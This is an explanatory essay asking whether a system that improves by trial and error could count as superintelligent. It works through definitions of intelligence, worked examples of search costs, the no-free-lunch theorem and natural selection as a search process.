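# Can a system that improves by trial and error be superintelligent? What "intelligence" means in the debate

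## The question and the terms it uses

In trial-and-error search, a system solves problems by proposing candidate solutions, testing them, keeping the better ones and repeating the process. Natural selection works roughly like this, and so do many computer programs. "Superintelligence" usually means a hypothetical intellect far more capable than any human being. The idea goes back at least to the 1950s and 1960s, when Alan Turing and I. J. Good wrote about machines that would outthink their makers. Whether a trial-and-error system could be superintelligent is a narrower question than whether anyone will build a superintelligence, and the answer depends largely on what people mean by "intelligence".

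The case for answering no fits into three lines:

1. The system reaches excellent results by trying a great many bad solutions and keeping the few that work.
2. Trying a great many bad solutions takes no intelligence.
3. So excellent results that the system reaches in this way do not show that it is superintelligent.

The argument seems to have no standard published version, and these lines are only one way to put it. Even if its conclusion is true, the system might still be superintelligent, and something other than its results, such as an inspection of how it works, might show that. The stronger conclusion that such a system cannot be superintelligent would need a stronger premise than line 2.

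Even the modest conclusion requires an assumption missing from the three lines, that a result is evidence of intelligence only if reaching it took intelligence. For people, this is mostly common sense. A student who gets a good mark by guessing, for example, has not shown much intelligence. But some definitions of intelligence are incompatible with this assumption because they are based only on what a system achieves.

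Line 2 is also less clear than it looks. A single trial may take no intelligence, but neither does the firing of a single neuron, and brains are still intelligent. The search also has to include some way of choosing what to try next and which attempts to keep, and these choices can be good or bad. Line 2 is most plausible for brute force, which is trial-and-error search that succeeds mainly through the number of trials, with little guidance on what to try. Searches rely on brute force to different degrees, so line 2 is more plausible for some than for others.

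### What "improves by trial and error" can mean

Line 1 covers three quite different situations.

Trial and error may have produced the system. Humans are the obvious example, since natural selection produced the human brain from variations, most of which did no good. Those trials are over by the time anyone assesses a person's intelligence.

A system may also change itself by trial and error. It alters part of its own program, checks whether the new version does better, and keeps or discards the change. The process is still trial and error, but after a thousand rounds the program may have little in common with the original.

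A system may also stay the same and answer each problem with a fresh search. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) mentions a project to use the computers of a hundred thousand volunteers through a screen saver, and remarks that this approach works best for jobs like breaking a code by exhaustive search. Each computer would test a share of the possible keys. Such a search improves the answer without making the program any better at breaking codes.

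One person can be an example of all three. Natural selection produced her. When she finds the door locked, she tries every key on the ring. After a few evenings of this, she tries different ways of marking the keys and keeps the one that saves time.

These situations differ, so a judgement about one does not carry over to the others. The code-breaking program seems to have no intelligence at all, because when it is given a new code it can only run through the keys again. That reason does not apply to a mathematician who proves a theorem in twenty lines. Her brain is a product of natural selection, which works by trial and error, but she does not run through all possible proofs. Nor does her intelligence show that the program is intelligent. For a system that changes itself, the judgement depends on when it is made. After enough successful changes the system might answer new problems directly,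 or it might only test keys faster, and we cannot tell which just from knowing that it changed by trial and error.

A process without intelligence can produce something intelligent. Natural selection produced the human brain over many generations, and the brain can deal with situations that never came up during that selection, such as algebra problems. A living person uses the brain without repeating the search that produced it. Highly intelligent people can also make things that are not intelligent, such as the pocket calculator. None of this makes an unintelligent process likely to produce intelligence, since selection also produced the tapeworm. One therefore has to examine a system itself, rather than how it was made, to tell whether it is intelligent.

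Psychologists have not always treated solving problems by trial and error as the opposite of intelligence. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, by the AI researchers Legg and Hutter (2007), lists some seventy definitions. One of them, by the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, includes the capacity to revise an instinctive response "in the light of imaginally experienced trial and error". A chess player who tries moves in her head and drops the bad ones would be using her intelligence in this sense. But Thurstone's trials take place in the imagination, so they need some picture of the world. The program that tests keys has no such picture, so line 2 fits it better than it fits the chess player.

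### What would count as superintelligence

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, though later writers usually date it to 1965), the statistician I. J. Good described a machine that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good reasoned that, since designing machines is one of those activities, this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

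This forecast is about self-improvement through skill at design. A system that made random changes to itself and kept the good ones might also keep improving, but we can't predict from Good's reasoning how far or how fast, because it assumes a designer that already surpasses human designers. In an earlier text, Good (1962) also considered letting a machine improve itself "by becoming larger", which need not take much cleverness.

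In 1998, Bostrom defined superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" in almost all fields, among which he counted social skills, wisdom and creativity in science. His 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which made the term widely known, similarly defines it as an intellect whose cognitive performance is far above the human level in virtually every domain of interest. The AI researcher Yorick Wilks, in his lecture *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (2019), which is critical of the book, quotes a looser preliminary definition from it and notes that Bostrom concedes this version is vague.

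Other writers set different thresholds. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, suggests that a superintelligence is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) write of systems whose capabilities far surpass those of humanity as a whole, which is a much higher threshold than surpassing any one person. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Superintelligent*, requires a superintelligence to be either better than all humans by a significant margin or optimal in every cognitive domain, where optimal means that nothing could do better. The second option covers games like tic-tac-toe, where even perfect play cannot beat a competent human. A very simple program can also play tic-tac-toe perfectly by checking every possible continuation, so brute force already meets Yudkowsky's standard in that one small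 domain.

None of these definitions mentions trial and error. Bostrom's 1998 paper explicitly leaves open whether the superintelligence is conscious and how it works, so it could be a digital computer, a network of computers or a piece of cultured brain tissue. A defender of the three-line argument could still appeal to the word "intellect". Bostrom uses it to exclude companies and the scientific community, which can do things that no individual can but "are not intellects". He adds that they do much worse than a single brain in many fields. For example, nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community. That example concerns performance, but the claim that they are not intellects seems to concern something further, which Bostrom does not explain there. If a bare search procedure is no more an intellect than a company is, it does not meet the definition, however good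 its results are.

### Speed, numbers and quality

*Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's summary of a chapter in Bostrom's 2014 book, describes the three forms he says a superintelligence could take. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together, and does especially well on tasks that can be split into parts. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot do at all, much as humans can do things that other animals cannot.

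Running more trials fits most naturally with the collective form of superintelligence. Blind trials are very easy to divide among computers, since testing one key doesn't depend on the result of testing another. But adding more searchers doesn't always help much. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of finding a fact on the internet. One person running at ten times normal speed would find it ten times sooner, while ten people searching side by side would find it only a bit sooner, depending on how much their performance varies and whether they find a clever way to complement each other. Repeated attempts at a problem have the same limit, because ten attempts that all fail for the same reason achieve no more than one.

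A mass of trials may also not be the right kind of collective. *Collective superintelligence*, an entry by Leo and Pablo in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, defines the term as a system of smaller intellects that vastly outstrips any current cognitive system across many very general domains. This includes collectives, which the 1998 definition seemed to exclude, but requires them to outperform everything that exists now, presumably including today's companies and scientific communities. A hundred thousand computers testing keys come nowhere near that, and it is hard to see any one of them as even a small intellect. A hundred thousand copies of a competent problem-solver, each making its own attempt, would be a more serious candidate.

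Speed is different because the number of trials depends on it, rather than the reverse. A machine that works a thousand times faster can run a thousand times as many computed trials in a day, and according to *Superintelligence 5*, the components of digital hardware are ten million times as fast as neurons. But a speed superintelligence must already be able to do what a human mind does, and the extra trials do not supply those abilities. They also help only where the tests themselves can go faster. Wilks points out that if he leafed through a phone directory with a superfast mind, his hands would still move at the normal rate. Similarly, a faster machine would not make the crop in an experiment grow faster.

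Some writers do not count speed as part of intelligence. Chalmers assumes that greater speed alone does not make a system more intelligent, and Wilks observes that very fast arithmetical calculators have existed for decades without anyone thinking them intelligent.

Quality is the hard case. Suppose a search finds a design that no human could in practice have found. The result looks like quality, but a patient person with unlimited time and paper could have run the same tests, which makes it look like speed. Pablo and Leo add in *Quality superintelligence* that a quality superintelligence must be at least as fast as a typical human mind, so a search that took a million years over each answer would not qualify.

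Trial and error seems more likely to supply quality when it is used to make a system, or when a system uses it to change itself, because the trials then improve the ability to answer. Bostrom holds that any of the three forms of superintelligence could in time develop the technology to create the others. Wilks finds this odd, and asks why faster thinking would lead to a leap in quality if speed and quality are independent. He argues that faster processing has not by itself made AI better, and that the improvement came from better theories and algorithms and from larger capacity. This is a fair objection to relying on speed alone, but a weaker one to relying on large amounts of computing in general, since Wilks accepts that greater capacity made it possible to carry out calculations people had long envisaged. Natural selection also went from no intellects to human ones through an enormous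 number of trials, although this took billions of years.

### Three families of definition

The definitions that Legg and Hutter collected can be grouped into three families. Results-only definitions measure intelligence by what a system achieves, regardless of the resources it uses or how it works. Marvin Minsky's is "the ability to solve hard problems"; Legg and Hutter's own, which they have also expressed mathematically, is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Resource-weighted definitions measure achievement relative to the resources used. Ray Kurzweil defines intelligence as the optimal use of limited resources, including time, and Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum define it as the power to find an adequate solution rapidly in what looks like an immense search space. Process-based definitions, which include many of the dictionary entries in the collection,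 require the right kind of internal working, such as understanding or reasoning. Similar thinking underlies an objection that Chalmers reports from the philosophers John Searle and Ned Block, that a system could duplicate human behaviour and still lack a mind. Chalmers sets the objection aside by stipulating that only behaviour counts for his argument. The families can overlap. In extracts from his paper at organism.earth, Good suggests that the evolutionary function of meaning and understanding may be economy, in which case process-based and resource-weighted definitions would often pick out the same systems. Breadth is a separate requirement that can be added to a definition from any family. Bostrom needs it, Wilks explains, because computers have long outperformed people in narrow domains from arithmetic to chess. A program that can only break codes lacks breadth under any of these definitions,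 even if it finds every key at the first attempt.

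## How trial and error finds solutions, and what it costs

Resource-weighted definitions compare what a search achieves with the resources it uses, which depend on how the search works. Every trial-and-error search has four parts: a proposer that produces candidates, a tester that scores or rejects them, a memory that holds what has worked so far, and a trial budget that limits how many candidates the search can test.

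A baker who wants a better loaf runs such a search. She changes the recipe, tastes the bread, writes down the best version so far, and stops when the flour runs out. Each part can fail on its own. If she only changes the amount of salt, she will never find out that the loaf needed longer in the oven. If she has a cold, she may prefer the worse of two loaves. If she loses her notes, she has to start again. If she has flour for only five loaves, even a good method will improve the bread only a little.

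The parts can make up for one another to some extent. A baker who knows some chemistry needs fewer test loaves, and one with unlimited flour can get by with worse ideas. The AI researcher Abram Demski notes in *Selection vs Control* (2019) that a powerful search algorithm generally has some "smarts" about what to test next, because every test uses computing power.

### A hidden string of 100 bits

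Suppose the task is to find a hidden string of 100 bits, each 0 or 1. There are 2^100 such strings, or about 1.3 × 10^30.

If the tester reports only "right" or "wrong", each wrong guess rules out a single string. Random guessing takes about 2^100 tries on average, and a search that records its guesses and never repeats one takes about half as many. At a billion guesses a second, random guessing would take about 40 trillion years and the search without repeats about 20 trillion.

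If the tester reports how many of the bits are right, the search can start from any string, flip one bit at random, and keep the new string unless it scores worse. With w of the 100 bits wrong, the next improvement takes 100/w tests on average, which is two tests when 50 bits are wrong and 100 when only one is. Adding these averages from 50 wrong bits down to one gives about 450 tests. *Collecting Coupons with Random Initial Stake* (Doerr and Doerr, 2013) proved that a search starting from a random string takes almost exactly the same number on average. The last ten wrong bits account for about 290 of the 450 tests.

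Flipping the bits in order is faster still. After one test of the starting string, each flip shows whether that bit was right, so the search needs at most 101 tests. *How Well Does the Metropolis Algorithm Cope With Local Optima?* (2023) explains that the random version is slower because it flips some bits many times before it first reaches others. It keeps its current string but no record of which bits it has already checked, so it needs about 350 more tests than the ordered search.

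All three methods are trial and error, but the slowest needs about 10^28 times as many tests as the fastest. The better tester makes this difference possible, but only if the proposer uses the counts by starting from the best string so far. A search that kept guessing whole strings without using the counts would still need about 2^100 tries.

Solving a problem in few tests does not show much intelligence either. Flipping bits in order is a very simple routine, and it needs few tests because this tester makes the problem easy.

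### When there is no partial credit

Scoring a string by its number of right bits gives partial credit to one that is nearly right. A bicycle lock with four wheels of ten digits each has 10,000 combinations. A thief who can feel each wheel catch at its right digit needs to try at most 40 positions, while one who can't may have to try all 10,000 combinations.

Many problems lie somewhere between these extremes. Silva (2026), in *The program is still there*, considers a puzzle in which the unknown bits come in blocks, and the score rises only when every bit in the next block is right. For k unknown bits in blocks of b bits, the best possible method needs 1 + (k/b)(2^b − 1)/2 tests on average. With 100 bits, the formula gives these figures:

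| Bits that must be right together | Average number of tests |
|---|---|
| 1 | 51 |
| 5 | 311 |
| 10 | 5,116 |
| 20 | 2.6 million |
| 50 | 1.1 × 10^15 |
| 100 | 6.3 × 10^29 |

A search becomes hopeless when many things have to be right before the tester shows any improvement. Size alone does not make it hopeless, since the number of unknown bits is the same in every row.

Partial credit can also lead a search to a local optimum, a string that no single bit flip improves, even if a much better string exists. A search that flips one bit at a time and rejects any drop in score gets stuck there. *Theoretical Analysis of Stochastic Search Algorithms* (2017) compares this search with one that flips each of n bits with probability 1/n, and so sometimes flips several at once. The second search can escape, but it may take a long time. With 100 bits, it flips a particular pair and nothing else about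 once in 27,000 tries. If all 100 bits had to change together, its chance would be 10^-200 per try, far lower than the chance of guessing the string at random.

Knowledge can replace some of the trials. Someone who already knows ten bits of the hidden string has only 2^90 strings left to try, so each known bit halves the work. Silva proves more generally that each bit of structure built into a search removes at most one bit of searching. The proof holds only under fairly restrictive conditions, such as that the score must be all or nothing and that only one program may produce the right answer.

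The law also applies only to searches that learn from scores alone. In another of Silva's puzzles, such a search needs about 2^k/2 tests to find k hidden bits, but anyone who looks at the first number in the data can work out all of them with a little arithmetic. Silva's own system includes a method that similarly infers part of a program from the data. This method is much faster than searching by score, but it misses programs it has no way of building.

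### What more trials buy

If each trial independently succeeds with probability p, then all k trials fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With a 1 per cent chance per trial, ten trials give about a 10 per cent chance of success, 100 give 63 per cent, and 459 give 99 per cent. For blind guesses at the 100-bit string, even a trillion trials give a chance of less than one in 10^18.

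This result depends heavily on the trials being independent. Suppose a system has a 2 per cent chance per trial of solving half of the problems it meets and no chance of solving the other half. Its average chance per trial is still 1 per cent, but after 100 trials per problem it will have solved about 43 per cent of the problems instead of 63 per cent, and it can never solve more than half.

The formula also requires that someone can recognise a success. Suppose one candidate in 1,000 is right, and the tester accepts every right candidate and 1 per cent of the wrong ones. It will accept about ten wrong candidates for every right one, so an accepted candidate has only a 9 per cent chance of being right. Running more trials would produce more accepted candidates, but each would be no more likely to be right unless the tester improved.

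Often a problem has no single right answer, and the aim is to find the best candidate available. Suppose tomato plants yield 5 kg on average, with a standard deviation of 1 kg and a normal distribution. The best of 10 plants would yield about 6.5 kg, the best of 1,000 about 8.2 kg, and the best of a million about 9.9 kg, so the last 999,000 plants add only about 1.7 kg. Each doubling of the trials adds one bit of optimisation power, Yudkowsky's measure of how rare such a good result would be under random choice, but in this example each extra bit adds less fruit than the one before. The returns would diminish more slowly if very large yields were more common than in a normal distribution.

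Inaccurate measurement makes this worse, because picking the highest score favors plants whose yield was overestimated. If the scale's errors are as large as the real differences between the plants, the top-scoring plant of 1,000 will seem to yield about 9.6 kg but will really yield about 7.3 kg on average.

Repeating the selection helps much more. Suppose the best plant's seeds grew into plants whose yields varied as much as before, but around its own yield. Ten rounds of 100 plants would then add about 25 kg, compared with 3.2 kg for a single round of 1,000. Real tomatoes would reach some limit long before that, but the example shows why it is so valuable to keep what worked and build on it. Demski similarly says that a filter, which selects only once, is a much weaker optimiser than a process that selects repeatedly.

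### Searching through every program

In 1973, the computer scientist Leonid Levin described a search that needs almost no knowledge of the problem. *Algorithmic Information Theory*, a non-technical guide to the field, introduces it with a choice between two methods for solving a problem. Someone who doesn't know which is faster can run both at half speed and finish in at most twice the time the faster one would have taken alone.

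Levin's universal search does this with every possible program at once. There are infinitely many programs, so they can't all get equal shares of the time. Instead, a program's share halves with each extra bit of length, so each 10-bit program gets 1/1,024 of the time and each 11-bit program gets half of that. The search checks each answer the programs produce and stops at the first correct one.

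If some program of length L solves the problem, the search takes at most 2^L times as long as running that program and checking its answer. This limit holds even if nobody knows which program works, and the factor 2^L does not grow with the size of the problem. With unlimited trials, the search would solve any problem that some program can solve and whose answers a computer can check.

However, the factor 2^L is enormous for all but the shortest programs. If a program takes a second to run, the search may take 12 days if the program is 20 bits long and 35,000 years if it is 40 bits long. A 1,000-bit program is only as long as 125 characters of text, but the factor is then about 10^301, so the guarantee is useless in practice.

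The search also depends on a fast tester. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, notes that a program's output could be anything, so the search has to check every answer. *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* adds that checking time counts towards the total, which puts answers that are hard to check at a disadvantage. Hutter's paper presents another algorithm that replaces the large factor with 5 and extends to problems that Levin's search can't handle. But it must find a proof that a program is correct, and the extra time this takes grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Hutter calls the resulting constants "tremendous", although he also says that people have used Levin's search successfully with some care.

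Writing the programs in a more suitable language can shorten the search. If a language has a built-in command for sorting, for example, programs that sort become shorter, and each bit saved halves the factor. The search is as simple as before, but the language's designer has put some knowledge into it about which programs are likely to be useful.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

No such knowledge can help with every possible problem. *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (Wolpert and Macready, 1997) proves that any two search methods perform equally well after the same number of distinct tests, when averaged over every possible way of assigning scores to a finite set of candidates.

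To see why, suppose there are three boxes, each of which may or may not contain a coin, so there are eight possible arrangements. Anyone who opens two boxes will find at least one coin in exactly six of the eight. It doesn't matter which box they open first or how they use its contents to choose the second, because what is in one box is no evidence about what is in another.

The theorem implies that, averaged over all problems, a method that always moves towards higher scores is no better at finding the maximum than one that always moves towards lower scores. Flipping single bits worked on the 100-bit string because similar strings had similar scores. If every string had a random score, a string one flip away from a good one would be no more likely to score well than any other.

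Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) use the theorem to argue against the idea of general intelligence in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They argue that no system can be good at literally everything, so definitions that demand this describe something impossible. They add that a system with limited energy would have almost none for each task if it spread that energy over infinitely many tasks. They also deny that humans are general, because even the best human chess player is poor by the standards of a computer, and people don't notice most of the tasks they can't do.

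Yann LeCun, who co-wrote the paper, had already argued in public with Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree, but said LeCun was confusing general with universal intelligence. Hassabis calls a system general if it could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, and he thinks the human brain comes close to this. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real brains have limited time and memory, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

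That reply is probably true, but nobody is interested in most possible problems. The theorem gives equal weight to every assignment of scores, and almost all of them are random noise. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) makes this objection to a version of the theorem about learning from examples. Under that weighting, past cases are no evidence about new ones, so someone who had burned her hand on ten hot stoves would have no reason to avoid an eleventh.

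The real world has more structure than that. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) measure structure by how far a computer can compress data. A random string has less than a one in 500 chance of being compressible by more than ten bits, but real datasets usually compress a great deal. They also trained neural networks designed for images on tables of unrelated data, such as airline delays, and the networks still learned useful patterns. They conclude that very different problems tend to have simple patterns, and that a single learner that prefers simple patterns can do well on many of them.

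This evidence doesn't show that one system could be the best at everything. A specialist may still beat a generalist with the same resources. But a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense only has to far surpass humans in virtually all domains of interest, and the theorem applies to humans too. A system could surpass humans that broadly and still lose to a dedicated chess program.

The theorem's more important implication is that a search must suit the problems it meets to reliably beat blind guessing. Wolpert and Macready conclude in *Coevolutionary Free Lunches* that doing better than random requires knowledge specific to the problem. This knowledge may come from a human designer or from earlier trials.

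### Trials in the world and trials in a model

A system can also reduce the number of trials it needs in the world by running some in a model of the world. This is one of the steps in the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "Tower of Generate and Test", which *Towers and Trees* (Godfrey-Smith, 2025) summarises. Skinnerian creatures, named after the psychologist B. F. Skinner, learn by trying things out and repeating what works. Popperian creatures, named after the philosopher Karl Popper, can first test their options internally and discard the bad ones. For example, a Popperian monkey can imagine falling from a thin branch and choose another, while a Skinnerian monkey has to fall to learn that the branch is too thin.

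Demski draws a related distinction between what he calls selection and control. In selection, a system can try any candidate, see how good it is and go back, and only the final choice matters. In control, the system gets only one path through the world, and every step counts. A heat-seeking missile is an example of control, because it can't fly to several places and then choose the best. A chess program mixes the two, because it can't take back a move in a real game but chooses each move by examining many possible moves internally. *Control vs Selection*, a post that discusses Demski's distinction, gives the example of considering several blueprints and then building only one house.

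The resources needed for each trial largely determine which approach makes sense. Demski says that if trials take almost no resources, a system can check every option and take the best. As trials take more, it has to choose more carefully what to test, and in the extreme case it has to commit to one option without testing any.

Slow trials are a problem even when they are cheap. If each test of the 100-bit string took a growing season, flipping random bits would take about 450 years, because each flip has to wait for the result of the last one. The ordered method would be much faster, because a farmer could plant the starting version and all 100 single changes side by side in one season, then combine the helpful changes in the next. This works only because the changes don't affect one another. When they do, the farmer may need many seasons, no matter how many fields she has.

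Some trials can't be undone. If each trial has a 1 per cent risk of an accident that ends the search, the chance of getting through 101 trials is about 36 per cent, and through 450 about 1 per cent. A system that needs fewer trials is therefore much more likely to finish, as well as saving resources. Running the trials in a model avoids the accidents.

But a model can be wrong. Demski notes that a search inside a model can do only as well as the model allows, while the real consequences decide whether the plan succeeds. The monkey that imagines a branch as stronger than it is will still fall. An extensive search may select plans that look good because of a mistake in the model, just as the best-looking tomato plant owed part of its score to the scale's error.

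A system that runs its trials in a model fits line 2 of the argument poorly, as does the chess player who tries moves in her head. A defender could reply that the player's intelligence lies in her model of the game, or in whatever proposes the moves. But Dennett (1974), in *Why the Law of Effect Will Not Go Away*, argues that psychology must not explain intelligence by assuming another intelligent part inside the creature, and gives natural selection as an example of how to avoid this. If he is right, the player's model and whatever proposes her moves must ultimately consist of steps that take no intelligence, such as the firing of single neurons.

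## Natural selection: design by trial and error alone

Natural selection is the clearest real example of trial and error alone producing good design. It has no model of the world in which to test candidate designs, so every trial is a living organism. Yet the process produced eyes, wings and the human brain.

Mutation is the proposer, and it consists mostly of copying errors in DNA. In mammals, roughly one base (a letter of DNA) in a hundred million changes each generation, so a child who inherits three billion bases from each parent carries about 60 new errors. The errors are blind, meaning they are no more likely to happen when they would help. The environment is the tester, in which some organisms leave more offspring than others. Inheritance is the memory, and the trial budget is the number of organisms that ever live.

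In *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, the writer Gwern Branwen uses companies to show what happens without the memory. Companies vary, and bankruptcy removes some of them, but a company can't copy itself as a bacterium can. A division it spins off may have none of the qualities that made the parent successful. Branwen thinks this is why, apart from having newer technology, the average company is little more efficient than it was fifty years ago.

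Natural selection also consists of many searches. Yudkowsky (2007), in *An Alien God*, points out that there are as many "evolutions" as breeding populations, and that they often work against each other. For example, foxes that catch more rabbits leave more offspring, and so do rabbits that escape more foxes.

### How many trials it took

In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, Yudkowsky (2008) credits evolution with 3.85 billion years and 10^44 experiments. He doesn't explain the second figure, and it looks too high if each experiment is one organism. In *Prokaryotes*, Whitman, Coleman and Wiebe (1998) estimated that about 1.7 × 10^30 new bacteria and other simple cells appear each year. At that rate, 3.85 billion years would produce about 6.5 × 10^39 cells, roughly 15,000 times fewer than Yudkowsky's number of experiments.

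Either number is tiny compared with the number of possible genomes. DNA has four bases, so 10^44 random guesses would be about enough to find one particular sequence of 73 bases, while a typical bacterial gene has about a thousand. Many different sequences can do the same job, which makes guessing easier than this comparison suggests, but hardly easy enough to produce a whole bacterium. Natural selection got much further because each generation starts from what worked in the last one, so evolution is not pure brute force even though its proposer is blind.

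A good mutation can spread only through its carriers' descendants. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*, gives a standard formula for the average number of generations this takes, 2 ln(N)/s, where N is the population size and s is the advantage in number of offspring. With a 3 per cent advantage in a population of 100,000, it takes 768 generations, which for humans would be about 19,000 years. With a 1 per cent advantage in a population of a million, it takes 2,763 generations, or about 69,000 years.

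Most beneficial mutations die out before they spread through the population. A mutation with a selective advantage of s has only about a 2s chance of spreading, so one with a 3 per cent advantage has about a 6 per cent chance. Its first carrier may drown for reasons unrelated to the mutation, and the same mutation then has to occur again before it can spread.

Adaptations with several parts take longer still. Suppose mutation B gives a 5 per cent advantage, but only to organisms that already have mutation A. When 1 per cent of the population has A, B's average advantage is 0.05 per cent and its chance of spreading is 0.1 per cent. Once the whole population has A, the chance is 10 per cent. B therefore usually spreads only after A has finished spreading.

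### Bits per generation

We can also measure the speed of selection in bits. If two parents have 16 children and only the best two breed, selection has kept one child in eight, which is three bits. Many mammals have smaller families, and luck affects who survives, so Yudkowsky (2007), in *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, estimates roughly one bit per generation for a whole mammal population, rather than for each animal.

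In an early estimate of this kind, the geneticist Motoo Kimura calculated that natural selection might have accumulated about 10^8 bits, or 12 megabytes, of genetic information since the Cambrian period began some 500 million years ago (*Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution*, 1961).

Worden (2022), in *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, restates a limit he derived in 1995. If each pair has N offspring on average, a species can gain at most about log2(N/2) bits per generation in the long run. He counts bits in the organisms' traits rather than in their DNA, so a species gains one bit when it goes from half blue-eyed and half brown-eyed to entirely blue-eyed. Real rates may be far below the limit. In his example, a new sense organ takes 40 bits to specify and adds 20 per cent to fitness. It needs about 1,300 generations to evolve, a rate of 0.03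 bits per generation.

The physicist David MacKay reached a very different result in 1999. In his model, every bit of the genome is either good or bad, and an organism's fitness is its number of good bits. If 100 million bits are set at random, organisms have about 50 million good ones, with a standard deviation of 5,000. If only the fitter half breeds, the average rises by about 4,000 in one generation. Sex shuffles the parents' genes, which keeps the offspring varied, so the next generation can gain about as much again. This gain is on the order of the square root of the number of bits. A population without sex depends on new mutations for its variety and gains at most about one bit per generation.

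Worden replies that no real organism is like this. A cell often needs a whole chain of chemical reactions, each with its own enzyme, and if one enzyme fails, the others are of little use. He and MacKay disagree largely about the tester. MacKay's model gives partial credit for every correct bit, like the tester that counts the right bits in the 100-bit string, while Worden thinks real fitness is closer to a combination lock.

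Real genomes probably lie somewhere in between. In *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022) proved a more general limit, which depends on population size and on how much fitness varies within the population. They found that selection accumulates information most efficiently when it acts weakly on each of many genes, and they note that many real traits depend on many genes with small effects. This makes MacKay's model more plausible than Worden suggests, but it doesn't show that any species gains thousands of bits per generation.

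Estimates of how much information a genome holds are no more reliable. Yudkowsky argued in 2007 that selection could protect at most 25 megabytes of a mammal's genome from copying errors, but his own simulation did not match the calculation, and he told readers not to cite it. *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?* (Peck and Waxman, 2025) describes a simple method that counts the bases where a change would usually do harm, which gives at least 49 megabytes for humans. The paper warns that this method is unreliable, because a change can do harm even where selection didn't determine the base.

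Their main example is a model in which every base affects the value of every other. In this model, a population with a genome of five million bases reaches a local optimum after about 17 helpful mutations. Any further single change would be harmful, so the simple method would count all five million bases as information from selection, even though almost all of the genome is still random.

### Twelve flasks of bacteria

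Nobody can watch a brain evolve, but the biologist Richard Lenski has watched bacteria evolve something simpler. In 1988 he started twelve populations of *E. coli* from the same strain. Each day, researchers move 1 per cent of each population to a fresh flask, where it grows for between six and seven generations. The flasks contain a little glucose, which the bacteria eat, and a lot of citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't use when oxygen is present.

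For more than 30,000 generations, none of the twelve populations could live on the citrate. By generation 31,500, after about 13 years, bacteria that could do so had appeared in one of them. That population had produced more than two trillion cells by then, at roughly 500 million a day.

Lenski's laboratory had regularly frozen samples, so Blount, Borland and Lenski could restart evolution from different points in that population's history. *Historical Contingency and the Evolution of a Key Innovation* (2008) reports that they found no citrate users among 8.4 trillion cells of the original strain, or among 9 trillion cells grown from samples of the first 15,000 generations. Bacteria from later samples evolved the ability significantly more often. Some earlier mutation, present by generation 20,000, had apparently made the final step more likely, much as A did for B. Later sequencing showed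 that the final step had copied an existing gene for taking in citrate to a place where it was active when oxygen was present.

Van Hofwegen, Hovde and Minnich (2016), in *Rapid Evolution of Citrate Utilization by Escherichia coli*, evolved bacteria with the same ability much faster. They grew ordinary *E. coli* with citrate as the main food and very little else, and obtained 46 separate citrate-using mutants, some after as few as 12 generations. They concluded that the trait was rare in Lenski's experiment because of the experiment's conditions.

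That doesn't contradict the replays, which showed that history mattered under Lenski's conditions. His bacteria got fresh glucose every day, so a slight ability to use citrate helped them little. In the 2016 experiment, the same slight ability could determine whether a cell grew at all. The mutations were equally blind in both experiments. A better tester made the difference, and the researchers had chosen it because they already knew which trait they wanted.

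### Is evolution stupid?

Yudkowsky calls evolution stupid because it uses so many resources to produce each result. He says a human programmer can design a mechanism with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon, whereas natural selection may need a thousand generations for each part. He also argues that human engineers given 3.85 billion years and 10^44 experiments would make products far better than anything in biology. He therefore wants a definition of intelligence to take resources into account, though he admits that simply dividing results by resources is crude.

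The figures for how slowly mutations spread support his claim about speed. His claim about the engineers is plausible, but nobody can test it, and he conceded in 2007 that people could not yet build a self-replicating machine the size of a butterfly. The citrate experiments complicate the comparison, because part of evolution's slowness comes from environments that give little reward for the first step towards a useful trait. A better proposer would still face that difficulty unless it could see several steps ahead.

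In a 2008 comment on another of Yudkowsky's essays, Adam Ierymenko objected that most of evolution is no longer simple mutation and selection. Evolution has produced better ways of evolving, such as sexual reproduction, pieces of DNA that move around the genome, and mutation rates that change under stress. Ierymenko concluded that evolution learns how to learn and therefore counts as a very alien form of intelligence.

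Sex is a strong example if MacKay is right that it makes the search thousands of times faster for a large genome, but the advantage is much smaller if Worden is right. Lenski's bacteria can't settle the matter because they reproduce without sex. Even at MacKay's rate, a human population would gain only about 10,000 bits, or little more than a kilobyte, every 25 years. A faster search can also still be blind, since shuffling genes produces more combinations to test, but a combination is no more likely to appear because the population needs it. Ierymenko has shown that the search improves, but that makes it intelligent only if learning without foresight counts as intelligence.

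In *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017), Dennett describes natural selection as having "competence without comprehension". A termite mound can look remarkably like the Sagrada Família, Antoni Gaudí's church in Barcelona, but only Gaudí had plans and reasons for his design. Similarly, there are good reasons for the shape of a bird's wing, although nobody had them in mind when wings evolved.

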